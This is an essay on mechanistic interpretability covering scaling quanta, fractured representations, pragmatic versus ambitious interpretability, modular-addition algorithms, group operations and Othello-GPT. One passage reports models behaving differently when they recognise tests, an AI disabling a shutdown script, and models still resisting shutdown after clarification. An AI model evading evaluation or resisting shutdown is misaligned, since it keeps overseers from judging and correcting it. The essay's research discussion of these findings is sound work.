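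The experiment requires a way to change the sum's helix without changing the helices for 36 and 59, which may share some of its directions. As a control, the researcher could make equally large changes in random directions. She could also test how well each account predicts the model's wrong answers on sums that weren't used to fit that account, since an account of how GPT-J adds should explain which wrong answers it gives as well as why it is usually right.

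## Views that reject the choice between the two

A language model could use an exact method to continue repeated text and a crude rule to guess dates. There would then be no single answer to whether the whole network implements a clean algorithm or a bag of heuristics. Some researchers have dropped the question in that form, for different reasons. They may think that a network is a long list of separate skills, that it can be badly organised internally even when its outputs are good, that its organisation is too complicated to describe briefly, or that useful work is possible without a description.

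### Skills learned in order of use

As networks grow, their average loss falls smoothly and predictably, but particular abilities can appear quite suddenly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, tried to explain both facts at once. They propose that what a network learns comes in indivisible units, which they call quanta. A quantum might retrieve a fact, carry out an algorithm or provide some other basic skill. They make three assumptions:

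1. A network either has or hasn't learned a given quantum, and its performance depends on which ones it has.
2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first.
3. The frequencies with which quanta help prediction follow a power law.

If we number the quanta from the most used to the least, the third assumption means that quantum k helps on a fraction

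pₖ = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

of the examples. Here α is a positive constant, and ζ(α+1) is the sum of k^−(α+1) over all k, which makes the fractions add up to 1. With α = 1, for instance, the tenth quantum helps a hundredth as often as the first.

Suppose that each example needs exactly one quantum, and that the loss on it is b before the network learns that quantum and a afterwards. A network that has learned the first n quanta then has an average loss of

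L(n) = a + (b − a) × (pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + …)

The sum in brackets is the share of examples that need a quantum the network lacks. Replacing this sum with an integral, which is accurate when n is large, gives

L(n) − a ≈ (b − a) / (α ζ(α+1)) × n^−α

Each new quantum causes a sudden improvement on the examples that depend on it. But there are many quanta, and each affects only a small share of the examples, so the average loss follows a smooth power law.

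The number of quanta a network learns, n, depends on its size and its data. If every quantum uses C parameters, a network with N parameters can hold about N/C of them, so the excess loss falls as N^−α. If the network needs τ examples of a quantum to learn it, the last quantum it learns from D examples satisfies D × pₙ = τ. In that case n grows as D^(1/(α+1)), and the excess loss falls more slowly, as D^−(α/(α+1)).

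Michaud and colleagues first tested this on an artificial problem made of 500 small tasks. In each task, the network had to decide whether three particular bits out of 100 had an odd sum, and extra bits indicated which task to do. Task frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4. The networks learned each task abruptly, and roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly. So the proposed mechanism works when the data have the right structure, which the researchers built into this problem.

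### Counting the skills of a language model

For real text, Michaud and colleagues used the Pythia models, language models of different sizes trained on the same data. The loss of the six smaller models fell with size as a power law with α ≈ 0.083. They left out the largest model, which didn't fit. On some tokens the loss dropped sharply at one size, as expected if a single quantum is responsible, but on most it fell at several sizes. They suggest that these tokens depend on several quanta. This makes the theory hard to refute with loss curves, because a sudden drop counts as one quantum and a gradual decline as many. They say discreteness is probably their riskiest assumption, and concede that a smooth process might explain the curves more simply.

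They also looked for quanta inside the smallest Pythia model. If two predictions use the same part of a network, the weight changes that improve one should also tend to improve the other. They therefore took 10,000 tokens that the model predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped them by the similarity of their gradients. Many of the groups made sense, including one of tokens that continued a numerical sequence, even though the numbers differed.

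The sizes of the groups should follow a power law with an exponent of −(α+1), or about −1.08. The measured exponent was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, so Michaud and colleagues consider the result compatible with their theory. But the difference is enormous for anyone who hopes to understand a network by listing its quanta. According to their formula, covering 90% of all uses would take roughly the 8,400 most common quanta if α is 0.24, and about 600 billion if α is 0.083. No existing Pythia model has room for 600 billion quanta, so the list for any of them would be shorter, but it would keep growing for larger networks.

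The test is also weaker because it uses tokens that the model already predicts well. These tokens contribute little to the model's average loss, so the groups may not represent the skills that matter for the scaling curve.

Later work questions other parts of the model. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model predicts the effect of parameter count well but usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with more training steps. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) describes a similar build-up of computations without assuming a power law. Michaud and colleagues themselves say that quanta may depend on one another, in which case usefulness alone wouldn't determine the order in which networks learn them.

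If this view is right, interpretability researchers will find a long list of mechanisms, some clean algorithms and some heuristics. Larger networks will contain the same common mechanisms as smaller ones, plus rarer ones. Induction heads fit this prediction well, since they occur in models of many sizes and form abruptly during training. The heuristics hypothesis also implies a long list, but its rules can be far smaller than a skill, and it doesn't predict the order in which a network learns them.

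### One skull, two networks

The quantization model treats each skill as a single module. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) suspect that ordinary training often builds several mechanisms for the same skill. They call the result a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured if the network computes the same thing separately in different contexts, and entangled if mechanisms that should be independent interfere with one another. The opposite is a unified factored representation, in which the network has one mechanism for each skill and keeps unrelated skills apart.

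Their main evidence comes from networks that each draw one picture. Each network takes a pixel's x and y coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running it on every pixel produces the whole picture. Researchers can also display each internal unit's activation across all the pixels as a picture.

One of these networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. A visitor saw 15 images and chose one or more as parents, and an evolutionary algorithm altered the networks that generated them to produce the next generation. Visitors had no fixed target, and one line of descent led to a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull network into ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then trained a second network, with the same layers but random initial weights, to draw the same skull by gradient descent. The two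 networks' pictures look identical.

The two networks differ internally. In the evolved network, units in the early layers are already left-right symmetrical, and separate units correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The trained network doesn't represent the two sides as symmetrical until its output layer, and many of its units show intricate patterns that look nothing like a skull.

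Kumar and colleagues then varied one weight at a time. In the evolved network, changing one weight opened and closed the skull's mouth, and changing another made the skull wink. In the trained network, changing any of the weights they tried distorted the picture in ways that meant nothing to a viewer. They chose the displayed examples to show both networks at their best, but published all the results.

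The trained network might have tidy features that don't line up with single units, as in superposition. An experiment tested this by changing many weights at once in random directions. The evolved network's skull image still varied in meaningful ways, while the trained network's still broke up. Tests with two other Picbreeder images showed similar differences.

These results show that identical outputs can come from very different internal organisation. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the general point in causal terms, noting that two representations can match on everything observed but differ under intervention.

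The Picbreeder comparisons are much weaker evidence that gradient descent is the cause. Picbreeder's visitors could only choose among images produced by altered networks. A network whose offspring were mostly smudges would have had few descendants, so the process favoured networks in which small changes have attractive effects. The weight test measures nearly the same property, but the trained network only had to match the pixels. When Woolley and Stanley earlier ran the evolutionary algorithm with a Picbreeder image as a fixed target, it produced networks with more units and connections than the originals. Kumar and colleagues therefore think that aiming at a fixed target may matter more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent.

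Unlike language modelling, the task also has no unseen inputs. The network trains on every pixel it will ever have to colour, so learning the symmetry helps only if it makes the fit easier. A network that had to draw thousands of skulls might do better with one mechanism for both sides. Kumar and colleagues propose this experiment as future work.

### Separate copies in language models

For language models, Kumar and colleagues rely mostly on a few odd failures. GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but it always answered 10 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. They conclude that it used different algorithms for stationery and animals. It could also have used one addition algorithm that received incorrect information about the animals. The answers alone can't distinguish these explanations, but activation patching could.

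GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the separate mechanisms may have merged, perhaps through something like grokking, or that each may have improved until the errors disappeared. Because both would produce correct answers, a model's success doesn't count against fracture, even though its failure counts as a sign of it. Testing the hypothesis requires evidence from inside the network.

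Some of that evidence already exists, and it supports their view less than they suggest. They cite Claude's addition of 36 and 59 as an example of fracture because it relies on rough estimates. But Lindsey and colleagues found that the last-digit feature Claude uses in this sum also works in tables and academic citations, as a unified mechanism would. Claude's method may be a heuristic, but at least part of it isn't fractured. Naganna and colleagues likewise found neurons that Llama models use for sums written in symbols, words and code alike.

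The hypothesis predicts that researchers will often find such duplicates, where editing how a model adds in one context leaves its addition elsewhere unchanged but disturbs some unrelated ability. Kumar and colleagues expect the worst cases where training data are scarce, including at the frontiers of knowledge. Whether a mechanism is duplicated is independent of whether it is clean, since a network could hold five exact copies of one algorithm, or a single well-organised set of heuristics that it uses everywhere.

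### Structure without a short description

Even if a network's code is fractured, a patient reader could in principle read the code and list the copies. A more pessimistic possibility is that the network's mechanism has no description short enough for a person to use.

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and computer scientist, has long argued that many processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can predict their results much faster than by running them. One of his best-known examples starts with a single 1 in a row of 0s. A cell in the next row becomes 1 if exactly one of two conditions holds: the cell above and to the left is 1, or at least one of the other two cells above it (directly above, and above to the right) is 1. The first five rows, without the outer 0s, are:

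```
    1
   111
  11001
 1101111
110010001
```

The rule takes one sentence to state, but the middle column looks random, and nobody knows a much quicker way to find its millionth entry than to compute the rows one by one.

In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), Wolfram notes that we have no scientific big picture of what goes on inside neural networks. He finds that even minimal models built from simple rules can learn. He concludes that machine learning samples the complexity that simple programs naturally produce, and doesn't depend on carefully engineered structure. If so, training selects whatever happens to work, and we have no reason to expect parts that fit human concepts. Calling the result a collection of heuristics would also be misleading, because the individual parts might not be understandable rules either.

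This is too strong as a general claim about trained networks. Ordinary training produced the network that adds modulo 113, and a few lines of trigonometry describe it. Irreducible processes can also have predictable features. In the example above, a short proof shows that every row after the first begins with 11. Particular questions about a system can have short, true answers even when the system has no short complete description.

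Hendrycks and Hiscott make a more practical version of the argument in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They compare large models to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by following each molecule. They doubt that anyone could condense the behaviour of an advanced model, whose weights fill terabytes, into a paragraph. If that were possible, they say, the model could probably be far smaller. A summary would also leave out unusual cases, which account for much of a model's complexity and are often the dangerous ones.

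They also point to the field's record. In 2020, researchers found that some methods for highlighting the important parts of an image gave almost the same results after parts of the network were randomised. In 2021, others found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to have a clear meaning on one dataset and a different one on another. For a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, researchers spent months on one narrow task, and their explanation worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. In March 2025, Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders lower priority after disappointing results, including worse performance than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests.

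Hendrycks and Hiscott instead recommend working from the top down, by finding patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to properties such as honesty and then strengthening or weakening those patterns.

The weakest part of their case is the demand that an explanation fit in a paragraph. Programmers can explain why an operating system crashed, though nobody expects them to summarise the whole system in a paragraph. A short explanation also doesn't guarantee that training could have produced a small model. Training may need a large network to find a solution that uses only a small part of it. For example, Nanda and colleagues improved the modular-addition network by removing everything outside its ten patterns.

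Their point about unusual cases is harder to answer, because a network's common behaviour might have a short explanation while its rare behaviour does not, and a safety researcher can't ignore the rare behaviour. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind reports in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that sparse autoencoders still fail to reproduce a significant part of a model's activations. However, larger autoencoders find concepts that smaller ones missed, so at least some of the remainder is a long tail of further features, as the quantization model would suggest, and isn't irreducible in Wolfram's sense.

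If the irreducibility argument is right, researchers will keep finding regularities that predict a model's ordinary behaviour, but their explanations will rapidly get longer as they try to cover the exceptions. To test this, researchers would have to measure how much each addition to an explanation improves predictions on unusual inputs. The failure of one technique, such as sparse autoencoders, doesn't show that a network is irreducible, because the technique itself may be at fault.

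### Working without the answer

Neel Nanda, who worked out the rotation method for modular addition, now leads the DeepMind team. In December 2025 he and his colleagues announced that they had given up the goal of complete reverse engineering. They think a network has both some legible structure that drives the main features of its behaviour and a long tail of increasingly messy heuristics that also affect performance. In their view, the field's successes have come from studying the legible structure, and the field has made little progress on the heuristics. They are willing to leave the heuristics unexplained if they can limit the effects.

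They now start from a practical problem in making advanced AI safe and choose a proxy task, a measurable problem on current models that should indicate progress on the real one. They try the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading the model's written reasoning. Their work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024, persuaded them to work this way. They had largely been trying to reproduce activations more accurately with fewer features, and came to think that success at this didn't show whether the features were useful. When they tested the features on tasks, simpler methods often did as well or better, though autoencoders were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for.

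The DeepMind team's main example comes from Anthropic, whose researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour and found that the rate had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had also become much better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations associated with being tested. When they subtracted it, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They did this without knowing what algorithm the model uses to recognise a test. But the direction might also have contained something related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could have caused the misbehaviour rather than revealed it. The DeepMind team doubts that this happened here, but a fuller account of the mechanism would settle the question.

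In another example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers investigated this without examining the model's internals. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, it always complied.

### The case for full understanding

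Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares the pragmatic approach to debugging software by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which quickly reveals mistaken assumptions. He also argues that if users know why a method works, it is more likely to keep working on future models, or at least to give warning before it fails.

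The shutdown example gives his argument some support, because the DeepMind team's explanation was good enough for Gemini but didn't carry over to other models. Another group, Palisade, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown after receiving the same clarification. The DeepMind team could only speculate about why, because those models aren't open to inspection.

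Gao also argues that ambitious work has ways to measure progress. Researchers can test whether a model gets worse when they replace a feature's activations with values predicted from its written explanation, or when they remove everything outside a proposed circuit. He points to a circuit from 2022 that needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain one simple behaviour. His team's recent circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. This is a large improvement, but the recent circuits come from new networks trained to have few connections, and extending the result to existing models is still a hope.

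Gao admits that every current technique scores zero on the strictest existing tests, which he takes to mean that the field has plenty of room to improve. Someone who accepts the irreducibility argument would take the same result as a sign that the goal is out of reach, and the scores are consistent with both interpretations.

In the discussion below his post, one commenter argued that full understanding is impossible because AI systems absorb more of the world's detail than a person can hold in mind. Even answering one question with certainty, the commenter said, would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the network. If the aim is only to give more reliable answers, it was unclear to the commenter how the ambitious programme differs from the pragmatic one. A supporter of Gao argued that if developers use a simple internal signal to detect bad behaviour and then train against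 it, they encourage the model to hide that signal, whereas knowing the mechanism might let them correct the cause.

Neither side has since persuaded the other. A later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, accepts that basic research is hard to justify when time is short, but objects to keeping the field's tools while judging them by a chosen downstream measure. The ambitious programme is still unfinished even for very small models. In January 2026, researchers were discussing *AlgZoo*, a post subtitled "uninterpreted models with fewer than 1,500 parameters".

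The two programmes disagree more about how much people need to understand about a network than about what it contains. To change a known behaviour, researchers can try an intervention and measure the result without knowing what algorithm produces the behaviour. They cannot rule out a behaviour on untested inputs this way, because they have no results for those inputs, and the heuristics that the pragmatic programme leaves unexplained may produce it.

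## Whether the same task yields the same algorithm

Explaining neural networks would take far less work if an explanation of one also applied to others trained on the same task. That depends on how far a task determines the algorithm that networks learn. If every network that learns modular addition does it by adding angles, a researcher who knows the task also knows what to look for. If a small change to the architecture or the random starting weights produces a different algorithm, she has to examine each network separately. Olah and colleagues' universality claim, that different networks form similar features and circuits, implies that she usually won't have to. Small networks trained on mathematical tasks are a good test of this claim, because researchers can train hundreds of them and try every possible input.

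### Clocks and pizzas

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared two kinds of small transformer trained on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, which moves more or less information depending on the input, and the other had constant attention. Both learned the task perfectly and usually represented the numbers as points on circles.

The network with ordinary attention used the Clock, the rotation method that Nanda and colleagues had found. The network with constant attention used a different procedure, which Zhong and colleagues call the Pizza. Constant attention can't help with the multiplication that the Clock needs.

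A clock face illustrates the Pizza algorithm. The numbers are 30° apart, with 12 at 0°, and the task is to add 10 and 3 to get 1.

1. Look up the positions of the two numbers, which are 300° and 90°.
2. Find the point halfway between them. It lies inside the circle, in the direction of 15°, about a quarter of the way from the centre to the edge.
3. Double the direction. This gives 30°, the position of 1.

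Adding 6 and 7 also gives 1. Their halfway point is in the opposite direction, at 195° and almost at the edge, but doubling 195° gives 390°, which is a full turn plus 30°. The halfway points of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so each possible answer corresponds to two opposite slices of the disc.

None of this requires multiplying the inputs. Finding the halfway point takes only a weighted sum. The network can double the direction using absolute values, since

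|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

and two units can produce an absolute value between them, one active for positive totals and the other for negative ones. Real networks use a more elaborate version of this approximation. For a circle of frequency k, with w = 2πk/59, the two methods give a candidate answer c these scores:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza is the distance of the halfway point from the centre, and the method is unreliable when this distance is small. On the clock face, 1 and 7 are exactly opposite, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their halfway point at the centre, so the method can't distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. Modulo 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but the factor is only 0.027 for the worst pairs, so a little noise can change the answer.

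### Telling them apart

That factor also lets researchers distinguish the methods. The score of the correct answer depends on the difference a − b in the Pizza but not in the Clock. Zhong and colleagues measured this by dividing how much the correct score varies among pairs with the same difference by how much it varies among all pairs. The ratio is close to 0 if the difference determines the score. It was 0.17 for the network with constant attention and 0.85 for the one with ordinary attention.

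"The Clock and the Pizza" also compared the effects of slightly moving a's position and slightly moving b's. The effects were 99% similar in the network with constant attention and 33% similar in the other. High similarity counts against the Clock, but it doesn't establish the Pizza, because any method that uses only the sum of the two positions would show it.

The most direct evidence came from keeping only one circle in the embedding. In the network with constant attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the resulting scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. But one circle got only 32.8% of the sums right, failing at particular differences between the two numbers, while three circles together got 91.4%. The formula is exact for an odd modulus, so each circle roughly implements a clean algorithm, but it performs like a heuristic because it fails on many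 inputs. The network is accurate because it adds up the scores from several circles that fail on different inputs.

It also had three more circles that seemed to compensate for the first three. Numbers that were almost opposite on one of the main circles were close together on the circle that compensated for it. These extra circles contributed little to the trained network's answers, but Zhong and colleagues conjecture that they mattered early in training, before weight decay shrank them.

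To see what moves a network from one method to the other, they mixed the two kinds of attention:

attention used = α × ordinary attention + (1 − α) × constant attention

As α rose from 0 to 1, the networks switched fairly sharply from the Pizza to the Clock. Wider networks switched at a higher α. Zhong and colleagues suggest this is because extra width helps the linear layers more than it helps attention. Some networks near the boundary may use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others. All the networks in this comparison answered every unseen pair correctly, so the switch could not be detected from their answers.

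Many networks fitted neither description. By Zhong and colleagues' criterion, only 34% of the one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. In some of the others, the numbers lay along a line or a looping curve, which Zhong and colleagues did not explain. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless calls the circle a "robust empirical regularity" and cites their paper among the evidence. The low percentages may exaggerate the variety, because the criterion requires the four main components of the embedding to be almost pure waves. A network that mixed two waves in one component would fail even if each of its units followed a single wave. Even so, a network trained on this task will not necessarily contain a circle.

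### Combining shuffles

Modular addition belongs to a large family of tasks that involve combining two elements of a group. A group is a set of operations in which doing one operation after another always amounts to a single operation in the set, one operation changes nothing, and every operation can be undone. Bracketing a series of operations differently must also leave the result unchanged. Examples include turning a clock hand by a whole number of hours and shuffling five cards. Five cards have 120 possible shuffles, or permutations, and unlike in addition, doing two shuffles in a different order can change the result. A network trained on the group of shuffles receives two of them and must name the single shuffle that has the same effect as the pair.

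Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks solve such tasks by a general form of the Clock. Mathematicians can represent each operation a by a matrix ρ(a), in such a way that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the operations. For clock hands, these can be the matrices of rotations. For shuffles, the simplest useful representation is just 1 or −1, depending on whether the shuffle takes an even or odd number of swaps. Another, called the standard representation, uses 4 × 4 matrices. The proposed algorithm has three steps:

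1. Look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them, which gives ρ(ab).
3. Score each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the shuffle that undoes c. The trace is highest when c = ab.

In the standard representation, the score is the number of cards that ab and c put in the same place, minus 1. The right answer therefore scores 4, and a wrong one scores at most 2.

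Their main network, which had one hidden layer, used these two representations. The two sets of traces explained 84.8% of the variation in its output scores, and keeping only that part reduced the loss by 70%. Removing the part of the hidden activations that matched ρ(ab) in the standard representation raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55.

Chughtai and colleagues then trained 50 networks on the same task with different starting weights. The networks differed in which representations they learned and how many. The researchers concluded that networks share a general algorithm (weak universality) but not the same features and circuits (strong universality).

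### Two explanations of the same networks

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same design but disputed even the algorithm that the networks were said to share. They trained 128 networks on shuffles of five cards and 100 on shuffles of six. Apart from the trivial case of multiplying 1s and −1s, they found no sign that the networks multiplied matrices. Instead, almost every unit responded to cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a smaller group divides the larger group that contains it. For example, all the shuffles that move the card in position 5 to position 1 form a coset.

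One of their examples works roughly like this. The card that starts in position 5 ends in position 1 if the first shuffle moves it to some middle position and the second shuffle fills position 1 from that same middle position. The unit receives one number for each shuffle:

| Middle position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the first shuffle puts the card | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
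| Where the second shuffle takes the card for position 1 from | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

If the two positions match, the numbers cancel and the unit outputs zero. If the first shuffle moves the card to position 4 but the second fills position 1 from position 2, the total is 2 + 2 = 4, and the active unit lowers the score of every answer that has the card in position 1. A total of −4 also means that the card ends up elsewhere, but the unit turns negative totals into zero, so the network needs another unit with the signs reversed. The 25 combinations of starting and final positions together identify any shuffle.

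This procedure is short and works for every pair of shuffles, so it passes two of the tests for a clean algorithm. But it also resembles a bag of heuristics, because the units vote separately and in no particular order. A person can state it briefly only because all the votes follow one template.

The network's output scores can't show which explanation is right, because an elimination procedure of this kind favours candidates that share more card positions with ab, and the trace in the standard representation measures the same thing. Stander and colleagues, who prove a more general version of this link, therefore relied on interventions inside the network. For example, they replaced the units' usual function with the absolute value, so that each unit could also respond to negative totals. Accuracy stayed perfect, and the average loss fell from about two millionths to less than a trillionth.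 Their explanation predicts an improvement, whereas they see no reason to expect one if the network is multiplying matrices.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, argue that each side had found a real property of individual units but missed how the units work together. In their account, the network learns a set of points that the representation rearranges. For the standard representation, these are five evenly spaced points in four dimensions, which behave like the five card positions. The network has a unit, or several that act as one, for every ordered pair of points, and all these units use the same scale of numbers, like the one from −4 to 4 in the table. As a result, a candidate's score depends only on how it differs from the right answer.

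Their account also explains why Chughtai and colleagues' 50 networks learned the standard representation much more often than another one that also uses 4 × 4 matrices. The task permits both, but the standard representation takes fewer units. Its smallest set of points has 5 members, so a complete circuit needs 25 units, while the other's smallest set has 10 members, so a complete circuit needs 100.

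Wu and colleagues turned the account into a program that proves a minimum accuracy for a network without trying every pair of shuffles, and ran it on 100 new networks. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them, but little or nothing for about half. Many of that half used inconsistent scales or lacked some pairs of points. A similar program based on cosets alone guaranteed nothing for any network. The coset explanation could still be right, because their translation of it into a proof may have been too pessimistic. A bigger problem for it is that they repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not have been using the coset method and got results in the same direction. Those interventions are therefore weaker evidence for the method than they first appeared.

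So even when the task, architecture and training procedure are the same, the most complete of the three explanations covers only about half of the networks. In *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) examined a related question: whether small networks trained on group operations also capture general facts about the group, such as which element leaves the others unchanged and which subsets form smaller groups. Their results were similarly uneven, and they conclude that researchers can extract such structure in some cases.

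### One algorithm at a coarser grain

Differences between networks may matter less when the networks are described more abstractly. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that Clocks, Pizzas and plain multi-layer perceptrons all carry out one abstract algorithm. They compare it to breadth-first search, a standard way to explore a set of connected points, which is the same algorithm whether a programmer stores the points in a queue or a linked list.

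The abstract algorithm is a loose version of the Chinese remainder theorem. Under the theorem, a number's remainders on division by 3 and 5 determine the number modulo 15. If the remainders are 2 and 4, the number is 14. Each remainder narrows the answer to a coset, and only one number belongs to both cosets. A prime modulus such as 59 has no smaller factors, so McCracken and colleagues replace exact cosets with approximate ones, sets of numbers that lie close together on a circle of a given frequency.

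In the earlier sum, 5 + 4 = 2 modulo 7, the candidates with positive scores were 1, 2 and 3 on the circle with k = 1, and 2, 5 and 6 on the circle with k = 2. Each circle only narrows down the answer, but together they identify it, because only 2 is in both sets.

To support this, they fitted simple waves to the inputs of the first-layer units in many networks, varying the modulus, depth, width and starting weights. Replacing the real inputs with the fitted waves preserved accuracy over a wide range of settings. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, as their theory predicts. With a modulus of 66, which has smaller factors, networks tended to learn frequencies that correspond to exact cosets.

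These fits also make the Clock and the Pizza look more alike. In both, the first-layer units mostly receive a wave in a plus a wave in b, with no product of the two. This suggests attention does less of the multiplication than it does in the Clock account. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) describes the two designs only as "claimed to learn" Clocks and Pizzas.

Part of the agreement follows from the definition, however, because any wave-shaped unit is active on an approximate coset, as McCracken and colleagues acknowledge. Their substantive finding is that many networks use waves of a few frequencies, which is less surprising than a shared sequence of steps would be. They extend the claim to shuffles by relying on Stander and colleagues' coset circuits, which Wu and colleagues found to be an incomplete explanation. They did not test groups between these two extremes.

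McCracken and colleagues' abstract algorithm narrows down the answer with several circles. This describes how the networks add, so it belongs at Marr's algorithmic level, even though it omits most of the steps. McCracken and colleagues place it at the computational level, but at that level the networks agree trivially, since they all add modulo n.

Three papers try to explain why training produces waves. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) analyses two-layer networks and shows how the random starting weights determine which frequencies a network learns. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) extends this kind of analysis to all finite groups, with each unit learning a single component of a representation. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) cautions that training may not find waves even though they can solve the task.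 It criticises an earlier analysis for assuming from the start that waves are relevant, and tries instead to derive them from the statistics of the training data. If these explanations are correct, the kind of feature a network learns would be predictable from the task and the training procedure together, but the particular features would still depend on chance.

The weak form of universality is therefore fairly well supported for group operations, provided that the shared description is abstract enough. Researchers can start by looking for waves, representations and cosets, which saves them work. Chughtai and colleagues hope that ordinary tasks also have a "periodic table" of universal features, but the candidates here came from group theory, and no comparable theory lists candidates for language.

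How abstract a description of a network can be depends on what a researcher wants to predict. She may need to know only that several circles together narrow down the answer to predict that a trained network will add unseen pairs correctly. But if she wants to predict which sums will fail first when she adds noise to the activations, she has to know whether the network is a Clock or a Pizza. A Pizza circle is most fragile when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other on it, and a Clock circle doesn't have this weakness.

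## Whether game and map models learn the rules behind their data

A network that learns a group operation is trained on examples of the operation itself, but a network trained on lists of game moves is never shown the board or the rules, and one trained on lists of turns through a city is never shown the streets. A network that predicts the next move may track the board, or it may rely on local regularities in the lists that usually agree with the board. If it tracks the board, it has what researchers call a world model, an internal representation of the situation behind the data that the network updates and uses to make predictions.

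Accurate predictions don't show whether a network has learned the rules behind its data or a collection of heuristics. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe a Connect Four board with seven columns and 1,000 rows, on which two players drop discs until every column is full. The only illegal move is to play in a full column. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

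### A board inside Othello-GPT

Othello is a harder test because the legal moves depend on the whole board. Two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 grid. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. The disc on a square can change colour many times in one game.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each move was one of 60 arbitrary symbols, one for each square that is empty at the start. The network received neither the rules nor the board, and the symbols didn't show which squares are next to each other. In new games its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. This accuracy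 didn't come from memorising games, because a network trained without any games that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the network's activations. Linear probes, which use only weighted sums, were wrong at least 20% of the time at every layer. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong 1.7% of the time at the best layer. The same kind of probe was wrong about 25% of the time on an untrained network, so the probes alone don't explain the accuracy on the trained one.

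Li and colleagues tested whether the network uses this information by adjusting its activations until the probe reported one disc in the opposite colour. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting missing and illegal moves as errors. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position, against 2.68 when they left the activations alone. The edit worked equally well for boards that no legal game can reach, with 0.06 errors against 2.59. A network that had only memorised correlations between moves would be unlikely to predict the right moves on such boards.

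### Mine and yours

The linear probes had failed because of how the discs were labelled. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) labelled discs as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move, and linear probes on the same network then reached 99.6% accuracy.

The reason is a little algebra. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 if Black moves next and −1 if White does. The disc's colour is then

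c = m × t

with 1 for black and −1 for white. If the network represents m, a linear probe for colour runs into the XOR problem, because no weighted sum gives this product. A probe with a hidden layer can produce it.

The new labels also made editing much simpler. Nanda and colleagues could change a disc's owner by adding one fixed vector to the activations. This left 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Erasing a disc the same way left 0.02 errors. This representation is clean because each square has its own few directions, and the later layers respond to them as the rules of Othello require.

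But the network's internal representation of the board doesn't explain everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, the network often computes the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, and increasingly so as the game goes on. Nanda and colleagues suggest that several circuits work in parallel. Near the end, most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. Editing the board representation still changed the predictions late in the game, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the network was still using it.

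### How the network works out one square

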